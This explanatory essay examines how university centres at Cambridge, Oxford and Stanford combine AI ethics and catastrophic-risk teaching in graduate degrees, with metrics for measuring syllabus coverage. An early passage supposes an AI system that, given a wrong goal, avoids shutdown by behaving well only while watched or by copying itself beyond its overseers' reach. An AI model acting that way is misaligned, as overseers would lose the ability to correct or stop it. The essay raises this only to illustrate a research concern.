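# Graduate teaching that combines AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk at university centres

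## Two research agendas and the centres that teach them

Research into the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has two main branches. AI ethics is the study of AI's moral and social effects, including whether systems treat people fairly, how they affect privacy and work, who answers for their mistakes and who gains power from them. Much of it deals with present harms, which are those caused by AI systems already in use. The other branch concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting damage on a global scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the most extreme form, and covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some universities pursue both kinds of research in one centre or institute and teach graduate students there. How much those students learn about each branch depends heavily on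 the degree they choose.

### What each agenda studies

Suppose a court uses software to estimate from past records how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a judge looks at the score before deciding on bail. A researcher in AI ethics would ask whether the program wrongly marks black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. She would also have to decide what a fair score is, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will usually produce more false alarms about one of them. And she would ask whether the defendant can contest the score. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that the lack of recourse against automated decisions is discussed almost entirely in the ethics literature.

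To illustrate catastrophic risk, suppose a company sets an AI system to run a long project on the company's servers, with internet access. If training has left the system with a goal different from the one the company wanted, correction or shutdown would get in the way of the system's goal. The system would then have a reason to avoid both, perhaps by behaving well while people watch, or by copying itself to a machine they do not control. Researchers in this field ask how likely this is, how the overseers would notice, and what would still protect people if they didn't. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

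The first researcher can obtain court records and count the errors. The second relies on laboratory tests, incidents with today's models and arguments about more capable ones, so experts disagree far more about the size of the problem. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, report that some experts worry about future systems resisting shutdown. They also quote Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thinks we are "very far away" from such a danger and worries much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory.

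### Why the two communities grew apart

The two agendas have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the work on catastrophic risk to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. Engineers later turned some of those worries into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work is too complex to check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave the field much of its moral urgency. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers tend to blame a harmful system on the institutions and historical inequalities behind it rather than on a badly specified goal. There is also resentment between the two fields. Some on the ethics side say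 that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already hurts, while some engineers complain that they can't tell what to build from a demand for "justice".

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the gap. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 using two lists of keywords, then mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. But 51% of the 4,564 authors in the map had work that matched keywords from both lists, so I would not read this as a complete split. Researchers' interests seem to overlap more than their co-author networks do.

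Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found an even wider gap when they used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two sets of ideas. By that measure, 95.4% were disengaged, and only 59 papers joined the two agendas on a shared problem. The percentage is approximate, because the researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. It also includes many papers with no obvious reason to mention the other field, such as technical work on noisy data. Still, the two fields share problems that a teacher could use to combine both literatures in one class, including how to explain a model's decisions, how to govern AI and whose values a system should follow.

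### Why "AI safety" means different things

A course with "AI safety" in its title could belong to either agenda. In an aeronautics department the phrase often means engineering assurance, such as proving that the software steering an aircraft stays within safe limits. Stanford University's *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)* page describes the mission of the Stanford Center for AI Safety similarly, as developing rigorous techniques for building trustworthy systems and establishing confidence in their behaviour and robustness. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation with nearly the same name, called in May 2023 for the risks of AI to be treated as urgently as pandemics or nuclear war. ITV News repeated this warning in *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023), its report on the new Cambridge institute.

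Scholars also disagree about what AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts an "Engineering Conception", which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with a broader conception that includes work to prevent harm from AI in general. Under the broader conception, a study of biased court scores also counts as AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's avoidance of *unintended* harm. This definition excludes a terrorist's deliberate misuse of a model, although misuse is a large part of catastrophic risk.

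*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) sets out a further complaint from safety engineers, that AI developers often treat a system as safe when it does what its designers intended. A self-driving car can follow its planned route perfectly and still hit someone, because "follow the route" and "do not collide" are separate requirements. Engineers trained in this way therefore don't consider alignment enough to make a system safe. Because of these differences, class descriptions and readings are a much better guide to a course than its name.

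### Combined centres at Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford

A combined centre is a university centre or institute that hosts research on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk, though researchers in the two fields may not talk to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the phrase "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but work in parallel without really interacting. A university can keep its degrees separate in the same way.

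The clearest example is at Cambridge, which launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) in November 2023 and placed three existing research centres inside it. According to the university's launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities but employs computer scientists and robotics experts alongside historians and philosophers. The centres kept their own areas of work under what ITH calls an "umbrella structure".

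The oldest of the three is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which dates from 2012 and studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. AI is one of these, along with engineered pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and volcanoes. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, has directed the centre since March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page.

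The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016 with ten years of core funding, according to its co-founder Huw Price (*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). It studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, and its scope covers the long term as well as the short term (University of Cambridge, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). The Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which began in 2022, develops the technology itself. One of its doctoral students worked on software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

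The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists each of its degrees under one of these centres: two master's degrees in AI ethics under CFI, one in global risk under CSER, and a master's and a doctorate under the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Students therefore join an institute that covers both agendas, but a single centre runs their degree.

Oxford spreads the work more widely. Its Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 as part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and its *About the Institute* page describes its mission as research on AI ethics, "including issues of safety and governance". Catastrophic risk is at most a small part of that work. It is not among the six priority areas in the institute's entry in the Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory, *Institute for Ethics in AI*, updated in September 2026. The research interests on the institute's *Institute team* page are mostly in privacy,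 law, care and the philosophy of mind, though one lecturer works on the distribution of risk and on duties to people in the far future. The directory lists doctoral scholarships, fellowships and an executive course, but no master's degree.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which made Oxford a centre for research on existential risk, closed in April 2024. That October, the university turned the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, formerly part of the philosophy faculty, into a separate institute, according to an advertisement for its new director (University of Oxford, 2026). The philosopher Philipp Koralus set up a Human-Centered AI Lab within the Institute for Ethics in AI the same year, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). The Oxford Martin School houses the AI Governance Initiative, which the University of Oxford describes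 as a centre for the safe, ethical and effective governance of AI. Oxford as a whole covers both agendas, but its ethics institute counts as a combined centre only if the term is used loosely, and a graduate student has to look for relevant classes in several faculties.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is in the School of Engineering. Two of its three co-directors are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, and the third is a computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs about software. The centre's *Executive Overview* (2026), written for possible industry partners, lists five research areas. They range from aircraft and surgical robots to the alignment of large language models, and one covers fairness and accountability. The affiliated faculty include specialists in algorithmic bias as well as Steve Luby, a professor of medicine who co-directs the Stanford Existential Risks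 Initiative. The centre therefore meets the definition more through its affiliates than through its mission, which is about reliable systems and does not mention catastrophe.

### The parts of a graduate course

In Britain, "course" often means a whole degree, while in the United States it means a single class that meets for one term. A fair comparison between Cambridge's master's degrees and Stanford's classes has to account for this difference in size.

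A core module is a unit that every student on a degree must take, and an elective is one that students choose from a list. Teaching catastrophic risk in a core module ensures that all of a department's graduates have encountered the subject, while some will miss it if it is only an elective. Electives also depend on staff and timetables, so a department may not run every one each year.

Teachers usually divide a reading list into essential readings, which students are expected to have read before the seminar, and further readings, which they may skip. A paper on loss of control therefore matters much more when it is listed as essential.

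Most master's students also write a dissertation, which can considerably change the balance of their degree. A student whose classes were almost entirely about fairness and privacy might spend her last months researching the control of advanced AI, if she can find a supervisor. But because each student chooses her own topic, a dissertation is weak evidence of what her classmates learned.

Finally, many universities let students audit a class, which means attending it without credit and usually without doing the assessed work. Curious students can use this to take classes in another department, but auditing is optional and does not satisfy a degree requirement.

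These distinctions matter for two questions about every course: how much catastrophic risk it covers, counted class by class from the published syllabus, and whether the same student must study both agendas. Covering more catastrophic risk does not necessarily mean that students study both. For example, a degree in global risk may deal with catastrophe every week and hardly touch on biased decisions, while a degree in AI ethics may require every student to attend its single class on catastrophe.

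## How to measure the catastrophic-risk content of a syllabus

A class-by-class count needs a rule for deciding which classes are about catastrophic AI risk. A seminar called "Superintelligence and human extinction" clearly counts, unlike one on racial bias in bail decisions. A class on supervising advanced models is harder to classify, because its teacher may be worried about an AI takeover or only about a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. The rule also has to work for both a Cambridge master's degree and a Stanford lecture course, so it relies on the session titles, and sometimes short summaries, that universities commonly publish.

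### Sorting the sessions

Each session gets one of four labels. An explicit session has a published title or summary that mentions catastrophic, extreme or existential risk, superintelligence or loss of control. An adjacent session is about alignment, oversight, tests of what models can do, or policy for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), but its published description doesn't mention a catastrophic outcome. A present-harm session deals with problems such as biased decisions or lost privacy. Everything else is "other", including introductions to machine learning, classes on moral theory and student presentations.

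The labels apply in that order, so a class called "AI risks from bias to extinction" counts as "explicit" even if bias takes up most of the hour. Such a class also deserves a separate note because a student is most likely to meet both agendas there. The label depends on the subject, whatever the teacher's opinion of it, so a lecture arguing that superintelligence is a fantasy still counts as "explicit". A lecture on volcanic winter counts as "other" because that catastrophe has nothing to do with AI. A class on safe flight software also counts as "other" unless its summary mentions one of the subjects above.

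### Three measures

The simplest measure is the session share, which is the number of explicit sessions divided by the total number of sessions, excluding holidays and exams. Adjacent sessions have their own percentage, which is not added to the session share.

The page share is the number of assigned pages on catastrophic AI risk divided by the total number of assigned pages. Each reading is classified by its own subject rather than the title of the class, so a paper on loss of control counts as catastrophic risk even if the teacher assigns it in a week on regulation. Only essential readings are included. Online articles have no page numbers, so their word count is used instead. If a teacher publishes no reading list, the page share is unknown, not zero.

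Minimum exposure is the least catastrophic-risk teaching a student can receive and still meet the course's requirements. To find it, count the explicit sessions that every student must take. Then look at every combination of optional classes that the rules allow, pick the one with the fewest explicit sessions, and add that number:

minimum exposure = compulsory explicit sessions + fewest explicit sessions in any permitted choice of options

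Minimum exposure matters most for deciding whether students must study both agendas, because it measures the least that any graduate has been taught, whereas session share and page share measure what a teacher offers. The minimum-exposure calculation assumes that students attend compulsory classes, which not every university checks.

### A worked example

Imagine a ten-session course called "AI and Society". Every student attends the first five sessions and then chooses any two of the remaining five.

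| Session | Attendance | Label | Assigned pages | Pages on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How machine learning works | Compulsory | Other | 50 | 0 |
| 2. Bias in bail and hiring decisions | Compulsory | Present-harm | 70 | 0 |
| 3. Face recognition and the police | Compulsory | Present-harm | 60 | 0 |
| 4. Automated management at work | Compulsory | Present-harm | 60 | 0 |
| 5. Testing and regulating frontier models | Compulsory | Adjacent | 60 | 0 |
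| 6. Could people lose control of AI? | Optional | Explicit | 30 | 30 |
| 7. Extreme risks from AI misuse | Optional | Explicit | 20 | 20 |
| 8. Superintelligence and its critics | Optional | Explicit | 25 | 25 |
| 9. AI and artists' livelihoods | Optional | Present-harm | 60 | 0 |
| 10. Deepfakes and elections | Optional | Present-harm | 65 | 0 |

Three of the ten sessions are explicit, so the session share is 30%, with another 10% adjacent. The page share is only 15%, because the three explicit sessions assign 75 of the course's 500 pages of reading. Minimum exposure is zero, because a student can choose sessions 9 and 10 and finish the course without a class on catastrophe. A prospective student could conclude from the session share alone that the course takes catastrophic risk quite seriously, or from the minimum exposure alone that it ignores the subject.

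Now suppose the teacher replaces sessions 7 and 8 with two more classes on present harms and makes session 6 compulsory. The session share falls to 10%, but minimum exposure rises from zero to one session because every student must now take session 6.

Session titles also affect the session share. If the teacher of the original course renamed session 6 "Advanced topics in machine learning" and published no summary, the session share would drop from 30% to 20%, even though the class was the same. The page share would stay at 15% because it depends on the readings.

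### How earlier studies sorted syllabi

Researchers have counted topics in AI ethics courses for several years, but the studies that describe their categories most fully either include catastrophic risk in a broader category or have no category for it.

Several of the early studies also drew on the same collection of syllabi. The researcher Casey Fiesler started it in late 2017, after a newspaper column accused academics of neglecting technology ethics, as a public spreadsheet where teachers could add their courses. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed 115 of these syllabi in 2020 and found 15 topics. In *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) compare their own results with that review. From its topics they mention philosophy, professional ethics, and civic responsibility and misinformation, none of which is specifically about catastrophe.

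Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than “If Time Allows”*, combined the AI courses from that collection with others from a survey of leading American computer science departments, for a total of 31 courses devoted to AI ethics and 20 technical courses that included some ethics. Two researchers read the material without fixed categories, agreed on a list of themes and applied it to every course. Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics courses, automation and robots in 71%, law and policy in 55% and privacy in 32%.

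Catastrophic risk fell under two categories. The "existential threat" of AI was part of philosophy and morality, which 45% of the ethics courses covered and which also included human dignity and the meaning of life. Superintelligence and the singularity (a hypothetical point at which technological change escapes human control) were part of the future of AI, which 26% of the courses, or eight of the 31, covered and which also included the future of jobs. A course could count towards either category without mentioning catastrophic risk, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many courses taught it. One lecture on superintelligence was also enough to place a whole course in the future category, whereas measuring the share of sessions would give 10% for one lecture in a ten-session course. In the technical courses, the most common topics were bias, fairness and privacy.

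Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, used the same spreadsheet to study how disciplines exclude one another from ethics teaching. Their survey covered 254 courses at 132 universities, but they could read the full syllabus for only 84, of which 26 were for graduates. They list Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among the works that computer science syllabi often cited. This is decent evidence that existential risk had reached some ethics courses by 2021, but weak evidence of how much students learned about it, since a teacher might assign the whole book, one chapter or only an optional reading. The survey also helps in estimating students' minimum exposure, because only 35 of the courses were compulsory, mostly for computer science students, and students could presumably avoid most of the others.

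Javed and colleagues used a program to sort their syllabi. They kept 123 courses from the spreadsheet, searched for others outside the United States and Europe, and ended up with 166, of which 49 were only for graduate students. The program put words that tend to occur together into ten groups, and two experts named each group after examining its fifteen most likely words. Five groups were about administration, such as grades and group projects. The other five were media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

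The program put the words "future" and "robot" in the philosophy group. Javed and colleagues suggest that "robot" might reflect debates about machines superior to people, for which they cite Bostrom, but also machine ethics or the use of robots in war or in care for the elderly. The program could not distinguish between these topics. It found no separate group for catastrophic risk, but it also found none for ethics, even though every course in the collection was about AI ethics. The lack of a catastrophic-risk group is therefore weak evidence that the courses omit the subject. A subject that takes up a week or two in some courses would probably be absorbed into a larger group.

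All three studies relied partly on the same spreadsheet, so their agreement about which topics are common is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. They also describe teaching from before ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest.

*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) covers more recent material: 24 usable syllabi dated between 2023 and 2025, which Hooper found through Google in the summer of 2025. Eight were at graduate level. She sorted their topics into four categories taken from earlier work: foundations such as ethical theory, practical guidance, present applications and their problems, and "Beyond the Horizon", for speculative subjects such as the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). Present applications accounted for 127 of the 285 topics and "Beyond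 the Horizon" for nine, or about 3%. Hooper counted each topic once per syllabus, so the nine came from at most nine courses.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a current figure for catastrophic risk, but it could be too high or too low. A class on how people and machines might merge would count as "Beyond the Horizon" without being about a catastrophe. A class on terrorists using today's chatbots to design a pathogen would fit better under present applications, though it is plainly about catastrophic risk. The checklist of suggested topics at the end of Hooper's paper does name existential risk, on the same line as the singularity.

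Other recent reviews are larger but address different questions. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) examined 955 AI-related syllabi from top American universities and found AI ethics in only 83, just under 9%. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) reviewed 3,395 syllabi to see how Indian computing courses treat AI ethics. Both papers introduce AI ethics through bias, privacy, accountability and effects on society. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model for part of its review of how courses handle fairness, bias and justice. In its sample, 64% of the courses were entirely about AI.

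The choice of courses limits these findings as much as the choice of categories does. Hooper searched for the phrases "AI ethics course", "AI ethics syllabus" and "AI ethics curriculum", which would tend to miss a class called "AI alignment". A low figure for speculative topics in her sample therefore applies only to ethics courses, and a university may teach catastrophic risk elsewhere.

### What a syllabus cannot show

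A course can be entirely about catastrophic risk and still have no explicit session. Suppose a computer scientist designs a course because she fears that people will lose control of AI. Her lectures have titles such as "Reward learning", "Interpretability" (working out what happens inside a model) and "Scalable oversight" (supervising work too complex to check unaided). If she publishes no summaries, every lecture counts as adjacent and the session share is zero.

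Adding the adjacent sessions to the explicit ones would represent her course more fairly but misrepresent many others. Companies use the same techniques to make a chatbot follow instructions, and a student could learn all of them without hearing why anyone connects them with human extinction. Reporting the course as 0% explicit and 100% adjacent is more accurate, because it shows that the subject is relevant but that its purpose is unclear from the titles. The readings may clarify that purpose, since any papers she assigns on AI takeover will count towards the page share.

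Even a detailed syllabus is a poor record of what people said in class. Garrett and colleagues point out that a topic missing from a syllabus may still come up in the teaching, and Hooper gives a similar warning about her own results. A teacher may also run out of time for a listed topic. One technical course in Garrett and colleagues' sample listed ethics for discussion only "if time allows", and most of the others left it until the last two classes. A session on catastrophic risk in the final week of term could easily be dropped for the same reason.

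Guest lectures are also hard to classify. A timetable may list only the speaker's name or the words "guest lecture", and the class then counts as "other" even if the speaker spent an hour on loss of control. The speaker's research is an unreliable guide to the subject, since a specialist in existential risk might talk about copyright.

Reading lists also change, sometimes during the term, so any count of readings needs a date. A syllabus from 2023 is evidence about the students who took the course that year. Old lists are especially risky to rely on in this field, because a teacher may replace half the readings after a new AI model comes out.

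Raji and colleagues could not find a public syllabus for 167 of their 254 courses. Garrett and colleagues suspect that their collection over-represents teachers who are active on social media and willing to share their materials, and who may not be typical. A one-paragraph course description can show that a course covers catastrophic risk, but not what share of its sessions is spent on it.

Two careful people can give the same class different labels. Hooper coded all her syllabi herself and had a second scholar check the decisions, and they agreed at least 70% of the time. Such disagreements matter more in a single short course than in a large survey. In a course with ten sessions, changing one label moves the session share by ten percentage points, so one ambiguous class title may account for the difference between a course at 10% and another at 20%.

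## Cambridge's master's degree in the ethics of AI

CFI's MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a nine-month, full-time degree whose first students began in October 2023. CFI published a summary of every elective for that year, from which one can work out the most and the least a student could have learned about catastrophic risk. The counts below are of modules because the summaries don't describe individual sessions. Much less is public about the electives of later years.

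### What every student takes

The University of Cambridge expects students to attend a 12-hour core module and at least four six-hour electives, for a minimum of 36 hours of taught seminars. Students also have individual supervision and sessions where they present their own research.

An older description of the core module from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists eight sessions over four weeks, divided into three parts. The module begins with the nature of ethics and the history of AI. Students discuss whether a technology can be free of values, and what roles people can have in relation to AI. The engineer who builds a hiring program, the manager who uses it and the applicant it rejects face different moral questions.

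The middle part covers current debates. Students ask how bias gets into a system and how to resolve it, when differences in power are a problem, and whether people should defer to AI on moral matters. They also discuss what machine ethics should look like and how to distinguish the virtual from the real. The last part deals with AI that crosses borders and cultures or serves very large numbers of people. It then turns to the future, including how to prepare for ethical problems that have not arisen yet.

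CFI lists 13 questions for the core module, and none of them mentions catastrophe, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest is about preparing for future problems, which could fit a session on human extinction or one on romantic attachment to chatbots. The module description has no session titles, so the eight sessions can't be labelled separately, but nothing in it would qualify any of them as "explicit" or "adjacent". There is also no reading list, so the share of pages on catastrophic risk is unknown.

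The current programme site, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, adds a recommended technical module, labelled "other", which gives students an intuition for how AI and machine-learning systems work. Students may skip it, so it doesn't change the minimum exposure, but it could substantially affect what they get out of the electives. The worry that training might leave a system with the wrong goal is hard to assess without knowing what training is. The centre admits students from philosophy, law and history as well as computer science, and the course assumes no technical background, according to the centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

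### The eight electives of 2023–24

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence offered the first cohort four electives in the second half of Michaelmas (the autumn term) and four in the first half of Lent (the term after Christmas). The labels in the table are based on the published titles and summaries.

| Elective | Convenors | Term | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentience and the robot rights debate | Henry Shevlin | Michaelmas | Other |
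| Gender and AI | Eleanor Drage, Apolline Taillandier | Michaelmas | Present-harm |
| Ethical considerations in machine learning and machine intelligence | Miri Zilka | Michaelmas | Present-harm |
| Race, colonialism and AI | Stephen Cave, Kerry McInerney | Michaelmas | Present-harm |
| Ethics of AI prediction | Claire Benn | Lent | Present-harm |
| Evaluation of AI systems: capabilities, safety and generality | John Burden | Lent | Adjacent |
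| AI governance: Intelligence Rising | Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin | Lent | Adjacent |
| Theories of socio-digital design for human-centred AI | Alan Blackwell, Tomasz Hollanek | Lent | Other |

None of the eight summaries names catastrophic risk, so the explicit share is zero. Two of the eight are adjacent, or 25%.

Zilka's module deals most directly with present harms. It introduces algorithmic auditing, which means checking a system for bias, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and finance. Students compare technical and legal definitions of fairness and learn where these conflict, as they do for bail scores. They also look at problems in the data, which are easy to miss without knowing the field the data came from. The module is also compulsory for students on an engineering master's degree, who attend the same four seminars as CFI's students. The CFI students then have their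 own two-hour workshop.

Cave and McInerney's module traces how racism, colonialism and imperialism shaped the technology industry and still affect what it builds, with examples including surveillance and medicine. In "Gender and AI", students use feminist and queer thought as a basis for AI ethics and look at attempts to build feminist AI. They also read feminist criticism of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists were among the first to write seriously about superintelligence, so students could encounter some of the background to catastrophic-risk research here, mostly through critics of transhumanism.

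Benn's module on prediction is harder to classify. Its students ask what counts as accurate, whether we can know too much, and when sorting people into categories is as much a matter of policy as of science. I label it present-harm because these questions arise whenever a bank or court uses a predictive score, but someone else might reasonably label it "other" as moral theory.

Blackwell and Hollanek teach human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, and relate it to ethical and political concerns. Their module contributes to AI ethics but is not about any particular harm. Shevlin's module is about whether a machine could be a moral patient, a being whose rights or wellbeing others have to consider. It considers future systems, but as possible victims of harm.

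In Burden's module, one of the two remaining adjacent modules, students learn why robust tests of AI systems matter to society, what alternatives exist to the usual tests, and why larger and more capable systems are harder to evaluate. The difficulty of evaluation is one of the main practical problems in preventing a catastrophe, since a developer who doesn't know what a model can do can't tell whether it is dangerous. It is just as much a problem for a hospital choosing diagnostic software. The summary gives a "societal / ethical perspective" as the reason for caring about evaluation and doesn't elaborate.

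The University of Cambridge has published comments by three members of the first cohort. One of them, Joseph Fennell, said the evaluation classes, the design elective and the core lectures best prepared him for work in fields such as policy and auditing. He also warned applicants that the course covered little law or regulation. Another, Jai Patel, wrote that the cohort had built a shared vocabulary "rooted in AI ethics and safety". Universities choose which comments to print, so the praise is weak evidence, but Fennell's warning is consistent with the module list, where only one title contains the word "governance".

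### A role-play about an AI race

That module, "AI Governance: Intelligence Rising", consisted of three weeks of a role-playing game and a discussion in the fourth week. CFI describes its subject as the international governance of "potential future AI technologies", which understates what the game covers.

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page on *Intelligence Rising*, Avin conceived the game after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, where he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well". Players act as political leaders and their advisers, or as the heads of technology companies. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years. The game focuses on "radically transformative" AI, meaning technology that could change most important aspects of life in practically irreversible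 ways.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) sets out the rules of an early version of the game for eight players. Two of them run the Chinese government, two the American government, two Tencent and two Alphabet, Google's parent company. In each turn, the players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. Every organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent", which its players can assign to research or products. They roll one die for each unit of talent they assign to a project, so a bigger team has a better chance of success. Research follows a tree of technologies, in which players must finish earlier ones before starting later ones. A measure called "world chaos" tracks the instability that AI causes.

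The rules put players under the kind of pressure that worries many researchers on catastrophic risk. Alphabet's players might be close to a powerful new system and want to use a turn to make it safe, but Tencent's players may be secretly working on the same thing, and talent assigned to safety is not available for the race. Avin and colleagues found that everyone often needed agreements on safety to reach a good outcome, and that in almost all games players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising.

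Later games went much the same way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the memories of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players in charge of companies tended to stress safety to governments and then neglect it internally. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. These recollections are good evidence of what a student who plays the game is likely to encounter, but poor evidence of what real governments would do, because they come from people who designed or ran the game and because its rules encourage competition.

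Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one of the game's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. If CFI had included that sentence in its module summary, the class would be labelled "explicit". Labels are based on the published description, so it remains "adjacent", but I think this understates how much the class covered these risks. Labelling it "explicit" would make one elective in eight explicit (12.5%), and minimum exposure would still be zero because the class was optional.

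The game may also have been the elective where a student was most likely to meet both agendas. Unemployment, inequality, surveillance and disinformation all came up in the games that Avin and colleagues describe, often several in one session. But Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they cast players as powerful actors and left out "marginalized standpoints", which are the main subject of the electives on race and gender. For example, a player acting as a president can order mass surveillance that no player has to live under.

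The second limitation they acknowledge is that the game assumes fairly rapid progress in AI. Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, and facilitators are supposed to say so in the discussion afterwards. The assumption looks less odd in 2026 than it did in 2020, but because the game always reaches transformative AI within about a decade, it can't teach students how likely that is.

CFI's summary does not give the game's rules, so the MPhil's students may have played by different ones. Seven of the 43 games were for university courses in Britain, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name the courses. The module shows that CSER and CFI shared staff, since Avin was affiliated with both. The two centres also collaborate on AI: Futures and Responsibility, a research programme on the long-term and extreme effects of AI.

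### The 70 possible choices

Suppose a student took exactly four of the eight electives. The number of different sets she could choose is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

A student can choose four of the eight modules in 70 ways. Of these sets, 15 include neither of the two adjacent modules, 40 include one and 15 include both. If every set were equally likely, 21% of students would take neither adjacent module, 57% would take one and 21% would take both.

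CFI asks for *at least* four electives, and a student who takes more is less likely to miss both.

| Electives taken | Possible sets | Neither adjacent module | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | 56 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 28 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

These figures are calculated from the list of options rather than from enrolment data, and students don't choose at random. Someone who picks the evaluation module because she worries about advanced AI will probably also want to play Intelligence Rising, while a student who came for feminist theory may want neither. The true proportions at both ends were therefore probably higher than 21%, with fewer students in the middle.

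The calculation also doesn't account for timetable clashes. Both adjacent modules ran in the first four weeks of Lent, and if they had met at the same hour, no student could have taken both. A student who took all four Michaelmas electives would have met the requirement by Christmas, before either adjacent module started.

On the published evidence, a student in 2023–24 could therefore have avoided both catastrophic risk and the adjacent material. Present harms were much harder to avoid. Five of the eight electives were about present harms or design, and each student took four electives, so everyone took at least one of those five. If design is not counted as a present harm, only one of the 70 possible sets of electives contains nothing on present harms: sentience, evaluation, Intelligence Rising and design. A student who chose that set would still have discussed bias and power in the core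 module.

This imbalance is reasonable in a degree with "ethics of AI" in its title, and a student could choose to spend half her elective time on evaluation and governance. That would give her 12 hours of adjacent teaching out of 36, while another student in the same core module might have none.

Students on CFI's part-time MSt in AI Ethics and Society all do the same coursework before the dissertation, so they cannot skip topics in it or add others. The University of Cambridge describes the MSt in terms of issues such as privacy, surveillance, fairness and misinformation, and mentions the long term only in connection with CFI's research.

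### How the description has changed

The University now gives more space to safety and the long term in its description of the MPhil. On the page stored in October 2025, for students starting that month, it promised to teach them to think critically about the moral problems that come with using these technologies. Its account of the programme did not include the words "safety" or "risk" or any reference to long-term consequences. The version stored in April 2024 was nearly identical.

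The University of Cambridge says that students starting in October 2027 will gain knowledge of the challenges that AI creates, "considering both near-term impacts and possible longer-term consequences". It says the programme has covered areas including safety and evaluation. Students can also explore topics such as algorithmic bias, the future of work, the geopolitics of AI and ways of assessing "large-scale risks and benefits", depending on their interests and on which staff are available.

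None of this names a catastrophic outcome. A class with the new wording as its summary would count as adjacent.

CFI's programme site, as of October 2026, addresses catastrophic risk much more directly. One of its nine topic areas is "AI Safety and Long-Term Risk", and the summary mentions catastrophic and existential risks, alignment, oversight and capability evaluation. The site's questions for prospective students include whether AI could trigger an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. One of three example "streams" that a student might follow is on safety and governance, and includes forecasting, international governance and the risks of a fast take-off (a sudden jump in what AI can do). The other two are on ethics and justice, and on policy and regulation.

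The site shows a password prompt, so it may not be final, and the University's page is the safer guide to what the degree offers. CFI describes the nine topic areas as running through the modules, seminars and research opportunities. Its streams have no fixed content, and students form their own from the electives they attend and the subjects they write about. "AI Safety and Long-Term Risk" could mean a whole elective, two sessions in the core module, or a guest lecture and a willing supervisor, so its place as one of nine topics does not show that 11% of the teaching is explicit.

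The elective lists would settle the matter, but CFI does not seem to have published them for 2024–25, 2025–26 or 2026–27, so the explicit share and minimum exposure for the current degree are unknown. It is no longer safe to assume that minimum exposure is zero, because the site describes the core module only as an introduction to key concepts, theories and debates in AI ethics and society, which could include a session on catastrophe.

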